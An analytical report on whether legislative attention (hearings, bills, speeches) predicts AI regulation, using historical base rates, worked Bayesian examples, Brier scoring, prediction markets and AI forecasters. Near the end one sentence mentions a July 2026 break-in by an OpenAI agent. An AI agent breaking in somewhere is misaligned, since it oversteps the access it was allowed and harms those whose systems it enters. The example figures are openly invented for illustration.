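Hearings in Congress may predict activity in the states better than they predict federal law. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* summarizes earlier work by Baumgartner, Gray and Lowery, who compared congressional hearings on a range of subjects with the bills introduced in state legislatures. Changes in the number of hearings on a subject affected the number of state bills on it in the same year and the next.

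The same researchers found little sign of influence in the other direction, from changes in state bills to the number of congressional hearings, in 12 policy areas between 1995 and 1999. The fullest version of the test had only 36 observations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also covered the states as a group, so it doesn't rule out influence by one large state. Vermont's food-labeling law prompted a federal law more or less on its own.

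AI fits the earlier finding fairly well. The number of witnesses at AI hearings in Congress rose sevenfold in 2023, and the number of state AI bills more than tripled in 2024. But ChatGPT could have caused both increases, and state legislators did not need a Senate hearing to learn about it.

State activity can also grow because Congress fails to act. After an immigration bill collapsed in Congress in 2007, state legislators introduced 1,562 immigration bills that year and enacted 240, or 15.4 percent, almost the same rate as for AI in 2024. If AI follows that pattern, a stalled federal bill is a reason to expect more state laws. However, the studies measured bills, and as New York shows, bills don't reliably become laws.

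### Mentions and laws in other countries

Legislative attention to AI is rising in most of the world. Stanford HAI counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21 percent. The 2024 average was still only about 25 mentions per country.

The number of new laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" hasn't followed the same path. In a slightly different group of 114 countries, it rose from 30 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, but it was highest in 2022. Most of that year came before ChatGPT's release, so the peak in laws preceded the largest wave of public interest.

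Stanford HAI counts AI laws in G20 countries from 2016 to 2025. The United States has 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, Italy 9, Britain 6, and China and India 1 each. The ranking is a poor guide to how strictly countries regulate AI. Japan's main AI law, for example, passed in 2025, is designed to promote research and use. The count also covers only individual countries, so it leaves out the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets binding rules across all 27 member states.

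### What members say about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines what legislators want done about AI's effect on work, which counts of mentions don't show. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, searched them in many languages for passages on AI and work, and used a large language model to code those passages. The coding separated whether speakers saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers from what they wanted done about it.

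The share of speeches about AI and work rose over the period but stayed below 1 percent, even in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were about helping people and companies adopt AI, for example through investment. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out 2.3 percent.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on workers | Main response |
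|---|---|---|
| Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic | Opportunity | Adoption and investment |
| Radical right | Opportunity | Adoption and investment |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Leans towards adoption |
| Green | Leans towards threat | Evenly split between adoption and regulation |
| Radical left | Threat | Regulation and restriction |

Radical right parties welcome AI, even though earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them.

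After controlling for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and favor its adoption, while opposition parties leaned towards calling it a threat and favoring regulation. This is the most useful result for a forecaster because it implies that the members who talk most about restricting AI are often the ones least able to pass a law.

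The study doesn't test whether speeches predict laws, and the parties might divide differently in speeches on deepfakes or dangerous models. But if these proportions held for all speech about AI and mentions doubled, most of the increase would be talk about investment.

### The EU and South Korea

In the European Union, only the European Commission, its executive, can normally propose a law. The clearest early sign of the AI Act came from Ursula von der Leyen, who promised AI legislation in July 2019 while seeking to lead the Commission. Members of the European Parliament asked for AI rules in October 2020, but the Commission was already preparing them. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and the Parliament approved the final text in March 2024.

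South Korea's framework act on AI began as bills that members of the National Assembly had been introducing since 2020. A combined version lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the result that December, 12 days after impeaching the president. The act supports the AI industry and imposes some duties, such as labeling AI-generated content.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's framework act |
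|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | The Commission | Bills by members of the Assembly |
| Early public warning | Von der Leyen's promise, July 2019 | First AI bills, 2020 |
| Final approval by parliament | March 2024 | December 2024 |
| Warning to approval | 4 years 8 months | At least 4 years |

No one seems to have published a yearly count of attention to AI in South Korea's parliament or the EU's that could be scored like the witness count in Washington. A 24-month window looks too short, because both laws took about twice that long. In South Korea, the number of bills was at least a sign that many members wanted a law. In the EU, one candidate's promise was a better sign of the coming law than any count of speeches. The surge of interest after ChatGPT came when the AI Act was already well under way, and it mainly affected the rules for general-purpose models.

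Most parliamentary governments control the agenda nearly as tightly as the Commission does. They decide which bills get time for debate, and few bills from backbenchers (members without a government post) become law. If backbenchers filed AI bills in nine sessions out of ten whether or not the government was planning a law, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the bills would not help a forecaster predict one. The government's published program for the coming session is much better evidence of its plans.

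Backbench attention can still matter in a few situations. A government with a narrow majority may adopt a popular proposal to keep its own members loyal, and a coalition may need the votes of a small party that cares about AI. An opposition that campaigns for limits on AI may win the next election, so its speeches are probably better evidence about the next parliament than about the current one.

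## Using attention to forecast AI regulation

To estimate the probability that a rise in attention to AI will end in a law, a forecaster needs to know how often earlier rises in attention to other technologies did. Most of the cases come from the internet, biotechnology and cryptocurrency, with one each from automated vehicles and nanotechnology.

### Automated vehicles and nanotechnology

In the summer of 2017, Congress seemed close to passing a law on self-driving cars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017), committees had held numerous hearings on the subject, and nearly half the states had passed their own laws because federal safety standards would have taken many years to write.

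The main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, dates from July 25 and had 31 cosponsors from both parties, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3388*. It would have given federal safety regulators new powers and overridden some state rules. A House committee approved it 54 to 0 within a week, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2017), and the House passed it by voice vote on September 6. A Senate committee unanimously approved a similar bill, but it was still pending the following May, according to Canis's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2018). Neither bill became law. Interest stayed strong in the next Congress, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, but no statute was enacted within the 24-month window.

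Hearings, cosponsors, committee votes and a House vote all supported the same incorrect forecast. Combining them would have made a forecaster more confident than counting hearings alone, without making the forecast more accurate.

Congress legislated quickly on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill on January 16, 2003. It passed the Senate on November 18 and the House two days later, and President Bush signed it on December 3 (dates from NIH's *S. 189—21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*). But the act funded research and imposed no duties on companies. Carlson (2003), in *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure*, put the funding at nearly $3.7 billion.

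The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 108-147* argued for the nanotechnology bill on the grounds that companies and venture capitalists wouldn't fund work with such distant payoffs. Federal spending on nanotechnology had already tripled, from $255 million in 1999 to $774 million in 2003, so the act mostly continued what the government was already doing. It counts as a hit if the forecast was for any nanotechnology law, but as a false alarm if the forecast was for binding regulation. Most federal AI provisions enacted since 2020 also impose no binding rules.

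### The combined record

The table scores 17 rises in attention and one law that came without an earlier rise. It leaves out episodes that are still open and those with no evidence of attention to score. It also leaves out the 2023 peak in AI hearings, because AI is the subject being forecast.

| Episode | Score | From attention to a binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Probable miss | No earlier rise |
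| Internet bills, 1997–98 | Hit | 22 months from January 1997 |
| General privacy, 1999–2000 | False alarm | No law |
| Section 230, 2019–21 | False alarm | No law |
| General privacy, 2021–22 | False alarm | No law |
| TikTok, 2023 | Probable hit | 13 months |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | False alarm | No law |
| Genetic discrimination, 1995–96 | False alarm, or a hit if HIPAA counts | 8 months to HIPAA |
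| Human cloning, 1997–98 | False alarm | No law |
| Human cloning, 2001 | False alarm | No law |
| Genetic discrimination, 2003–04 | False alarm | 55 months |
| Genetic discrimination, 2007 | Hit | About 13 months from the House vote |
| BIOSECURE, 2024 | Probable hit | 15 months from the House vote |
| Libra, 2019 | False alarm, or a hit for crypto in general | 28 months to the tax provision |
| Crypto, 2021 | Hit, but a probable miss for tax reporting | About 5 months |
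| Crypto, 2022 | False alarm | About 30 months from the end of 2022 |
| Automated vehicles, 2017 | False alarm | No law in the window |
| Nanotechnology, 2003 | False alarm | Only a funding law |

Five of the 17 rises were hits, ten were false alarms, and two depend on what counts as the same subject. The hit rate is 29 percent, or 41 percent if the two doubtful cases are counted as hits.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the chance that attention to AI will end in a law. The 17 cases are not a random sample, and they cover only 11 separate subjects. Even if the sample were random, five hits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 53 percent.

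The larger problem is that the table includes only cases people remember. They remember the human cloning debate because it was dramatic and COPPA because it is still in force. Technologies that got a few hearings and were then forgotten are missing, so the real share of false alarms is probably higher. Laws that passed without much notice are missing too, so the table probably also understates misses.

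The lags are also less informative than they look, because the scoring rule counts only lags of less than 24 months as hits. The genetic discrimination and stablecoin laws eventually passed, but too late to count, so they are scored as false alarms.

Finally, the table has no quiet periods, so it can't supply a likelihood ratio, the number a forecaster needs most.

### A worked update

The arithmetic is still worth learning because it shows how little a weak signal should move a forecast. All the numbers in this example are invented.

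Suppose the chance of a binding federal AI statute within a year is 10 percent before anyone looks at attention. Attention is high in 80 percent of the cases that end in a law and in 50 percent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 50, or 1.6. To apply it, the forecaster converts the probability to odds, multiplies, and converts back:

10% = odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111

0.111 × 1.6 = 0.178

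0.178 / 1.178 = 15.1%

High attention raises the forecast probability of a law from 10 to about 15 percent. The table shows the same calculation as counts in 1,000 hypothetical years and adds another signal, a committee's approval of a binding AI bill. A committee approves such a bill in 90 percent of the years that end in a law and in 15 percent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

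| | Law follows | No law follows | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| High attention | 80 | 450 | 15% |
| Low attention | 20 | 450 | 4% |
| Committee approval | 90 | 135 | 40% |
| No committee approval | 10 | 765 | 1% |

Committee approval raises the chance of a law passing to 40 percent, almost entirely because it gives fewer false alarms than high attention does. If approval came before only 80 percent of laws, as high attention does, the chance would still be 37 percent. Hearings and bills are common in years when no law passes, but committee votes are rarer.

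That advantage shrinks when many bills are pending. Clearing committee multiplies a specific bill's odds by roughly ten, but eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 alone. If at least one AI bill clears committee in 45 percent of years without a law, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the forecast rises only to 18 percent.

One easy mistake is to multiply the ratios for attention and committee approval, which gives 9.6 and a forecast of 52 percent. This counts much of the same evidence twice, because committees mostly vote on subjects that already have attention. If attention is high every time a committee votes, the attention count adds no information once the vote is known, and the forecast stays at 40 percent.

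The other mistake is to update on attention that the base rate already reflects. Attention to AI has been high since 2023. A forecaster whose 10 percent base rate comes from high-attention years shouldn't raise it just because 2027 also has many hearings, or raise it again each month the hearings continue.

The forecast also depends on how often attention is high in years without a law, which nobody has measured well. It rises to only 11 percent if attention is high in 70 percent of those years, and to 23 percent if attention is high in 30 percent.

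### How to test the signal properly

A researcher could replace the invented numbers with real ones by running a back-test, which means forecasting from what people could have known at a past date and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Back-tests go wrong easily. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens with AI systems, but most of the problems would also affect a person forecasting with a spreadsheet.

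The data have to be frozen as they stood at each date. Paleka and colleagues give an example from finance: in 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases now hold only the new figures. Counts of AI laws are also revised, and Stanford HAI's total for the United States fell from 27 to 25. Limiting a web search to pages published before a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because later events can affect which pages rank highly. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and found articles about American politics near the top, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021. A search for early AI bills would probably favor the ones that later became important.

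The researcher also has to choose the questions, the outcome and the time limit before looking at the results. Suppose someone in 2026 collects only questions that have already been settled, and one of them is whether Congress will regulate AI before 2030. Its answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one widely used set had this flaw, and at least 10 percent in another.

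To be useful for forecasting, legislative attention has to improve on a simple baseline. A reasonable baseline would use party control and the number of AI laws passed in the previous year, both of which are quick to look up. If adding hearings doesn't make the forecast more accurate, they are only a slower way to measure party control.

The usual way to compare forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability (p) and the outcome (o), which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

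Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a law passes in one year out of ten. A forecaster who says 10 percent every year scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.090. A second forecaster uses legislative attention and says 15 percent in each of five busy years and 4 percent in each of five quiet ones. This forecaster scores (0.85² + 4 × 0.15² + 5 × 0.04²) / 10 = 0.082 if the law passes in a busy year but 0.104 if it passes in a quiet one, so the timing of a single law determines which forecaster looks more skilled.

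Over the 1,000 imaginary years, attention improves the score only from 0.090 to 0.087, while committee approval improves it to 0.064. By a rough calculation, showing that the gain isn't due to chance would take more than 400 cases for attention and a little over 100 for committee approval. AI provides only one case a year, so the only practical solution is to pool many subjects over several decades, choosing them without checking which ones led to laws.

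The cases should also span several elections. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can bet on one outcome of a close election and make every other forecast fit it, which produces an excellent score about half the time. A forecaster could score well the same way on a test of AI legislation that covered only one Congress.

### What forecasters have predicted

Nobody seems to have run such a test for AI laws, but there is a small public record of forecasts from two kinds of site. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a chance of about 13 percent. Other sites ask people for probabilities directly and combine them.

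Participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* forecast whether a binding AI law would pass before January 1, 2026. None did. The final crowd forecast was 1 percent, which proves little because it was easy to make in the last days of December. But the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* indicates that the crowd was already at about 1 percent in mid-July, when Congress had more than five months left. The participants evidently didn't think that year's many AI hearings made a law likely.

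A contract sold through the broker Robinhood implied the same answer, trading at 1 cent in mid-December 2025 (Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*). The Take It Down Act didn't count under the contract's rules, which required a law to limit large language models themselves. A ban on using such models to create intimate images would have qualified. The act had much the same status under the RAND question.

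These definitions are narrower than the one in the table of past technologies, which counts any binding statute on the same technology. A forecaster who applied a base rate from the table to the Robinhood contract would have started with a probability that was much too high.

Prices for 2026 varied more. Polymarket, a prediction market, had a contract on whether a law restricting the release, training or use of AI would pass by the end of the year. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists its price as 30 cents on May 11, and *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) lists it as 13 cents on May 30. Traders had exchanged only about $99,000 in more than six months, so a few people could have caused the drop.

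Metaculus' question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had more forecasters, with 820 people giving a combined probability of 21 percent in late July. An executive order would count, but only if it put a new safety requirement on private companies because of how capable their models are. That rules out the voluntary White House Accord signed in September.

Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a play-money market on the same question, stood at 26 percent in May. One trader, an automated account, raised its estimate from 12 percent in the spring to 45 percent, citing the White House's statement that it was studying an order to vet new models and a unanimous committee vote on a chatbot bill. It didn't cite any count of hearings or bills. This is only one bot's reasoning, but it used the kind of evidence favored in the worked example.

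| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: binding AI law before 2026 | July and December 2025 | About 1% | No law |
| Robinhood: law on large language models in 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 1% | No law |
| Polymarket: AI safety law by the end of 2026 | May 2026 | 30%, then 13% | Open |
| Metaculus: AI safety law or order in 2026 | Late July 2026 | 21% | Open |

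Other markets covered what kind of law might pass. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave restrictions on deepfakes of real people a 43 percent chance by January 3, 2027, and restrictions on AI models above a certain size a 13 percent chance. They evidently expected narrow laws before broad ones, as happened with the internet. The following month, traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance at 38 percent. That now looks far too high, but only six people had traded.

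Forecasts over longer periods are higher, as expected. In August 2025, Metaculus forecast at most a 35 percent chance that a law, regulation or executive order would make safety checks on AI models mandatory before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025)).

Some published predictions are hard to score. The annual *State of AI* report predicted that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* counts only the Supreme Court ruling as still open. But the December 2025 order didn't ban any state law, so a stricter scorer might have marked the first half of the prediction wrong.

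### Language models as forecasters

AI systems have become very good general forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several are now about as accurate on the ForecastBench test as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reported that professional forecasters still outperformed bots on live questions.

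Neither result is specific to legislation. A language model's overall score is also a poor guide to how well it handles any one subject. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six older models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without access to news. On questions from after the models' training, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always predicting the average outcome. On politics alone, their scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.219, but each model was scored on at most 64 politics questions, so much of that spread could be luck.

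In Le and colleagues' test on AI bills, telling a model about earlier events helped only with bills that had such events on record, and 64 percent of the bills had none. A forecaster therefore can't expect earlier events to help with an ordinary bill that nobody has written about.

Older bills aren't a fair test of a model trained on text that reveals how they ended, even if the model is told to ignore the outcomes. The Metaculus review cites a study in which models told to ignore the outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52 percent from those of models that had no information about it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More (2026)* breaks a model's explanation into single claims and checks the date of each, so that a forecast can rest only on claims that were available at the time. More simply, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model with fixed, published weights and testing it only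 on text from after its release.

Testing a forecast of which bills Congress will pass can take two years, because a bill introduced in January 2027 can stay alive until January 2029. By then the model will be badly out of date. Predicting committee votes within 90 days would give a faster test, but those votes matter less than laws.

AI forecasters can already answer questions about AI policy, whether or not anyone has tested them on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports the probabilities two of them gave for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on data centers. Their answers were 1 and 2.2 percent. The writer, who supports such a treaty, decided the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. That may be right, but people could make the same objection to nearly any forecast of AI regulation they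 dislike.

### What could break the pattern

Every base rate assumes that the future resembles the past, and AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make old cases misleading.

AI is changing faster. On ForecastBench, the median public forecast once ranked second, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, and nine months later the best AI systems had matched the superforecasters. A bill can easily spend that long in committee. Rapid change gives Congress more reason to act, but it also makes legislative text go out of date, which was already an argument against detailed standards for automated vehicles in 2017. Members may respond by giving an agency broad powers, as the three frontier proposals would, but broad powers are usually harder to pass than a narrow rule.

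A disaster could also produce hearings and a law almost at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a major AI disaster in a given year is 20 percent, and that Congress passes a binding law that year with a probability of 40 percent if the disaster happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a law is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12 percent, and two thirds of it comes from the disaster, which a forecaster can't predict by counting earlier hearings. Studying AI incidents would then be more useful than studying committee calendars. The July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI agent is a reason not to set the 40 percent much higher, because it led to new bills within days but no law by December.

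Voluntary agreements could take the place of a statute, as the NIH guidelines helped to do for recombinant DNA. If companies carry out the audits they promised in the White House Accord, members of Congress who are unsure about regulation will have a good excuse to wait. But the audits could also make a statute more likely, because companies that already pay for them have less to lose from a law that requires them, and may want one that binds their competitors. The minimum standards due on January 31, 2027, should give some indication of which is more likely, since vague standards would leave Congress much more to do.

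Legislative attention may become a less reliable predictor of regulation because people are watching it. Journalists and advocacy groups cite the number of AI bills as a sign of momentum, which gives legislators a reason to file more and lobbyists a reason to ask for them. No one seems to have measured this effect, but it should be largest for bills and smallest for votes.

### Will AI law come faster this time?

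The argument for a faster law starts with the three detailed proposals for frontier AI that members had written by December 2026, which give the next Congress text to work from. The heads of the largest AI companies have asked for a slowdown, whereas internet companies spent years fighting privacy bills. None of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, which removes the dispute that did the most to stop general privacy legislation. The next Congress will also have two full years and two annual defense bills in which to act.

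Company support does less to help a bill pass than it seems to. The crypto industry spent heavily to get the CLARITY Act passed, but it failed in the Senate, and less than a month later, on October 10, 2026, traders on Polymarket gave it a 5 percent chance of passing (24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026)). The proposals may also lose Republican votes because they leave out preemption. And all three are broad, while the laws that moved fastest in the past had narrow targets.

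The record therefore suggests that some narrow binding provision, such as limits on chip sales inside a defense bill, is fairly likely and a general law on advanced AI much less likely within a year. If a general law does pass in that time, the most likely reason would be a serious disaster.

From January 2027, forecasters will also have to read committee votes differently. Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president, so their committees can approve strong AI bills that he would never sign. Committee approval will be common even in years when no law passes, so its likelihood ratio will fall. Republican votes for those bills, especially in the Senate, and White House statements about what the president would accept will be more informative.
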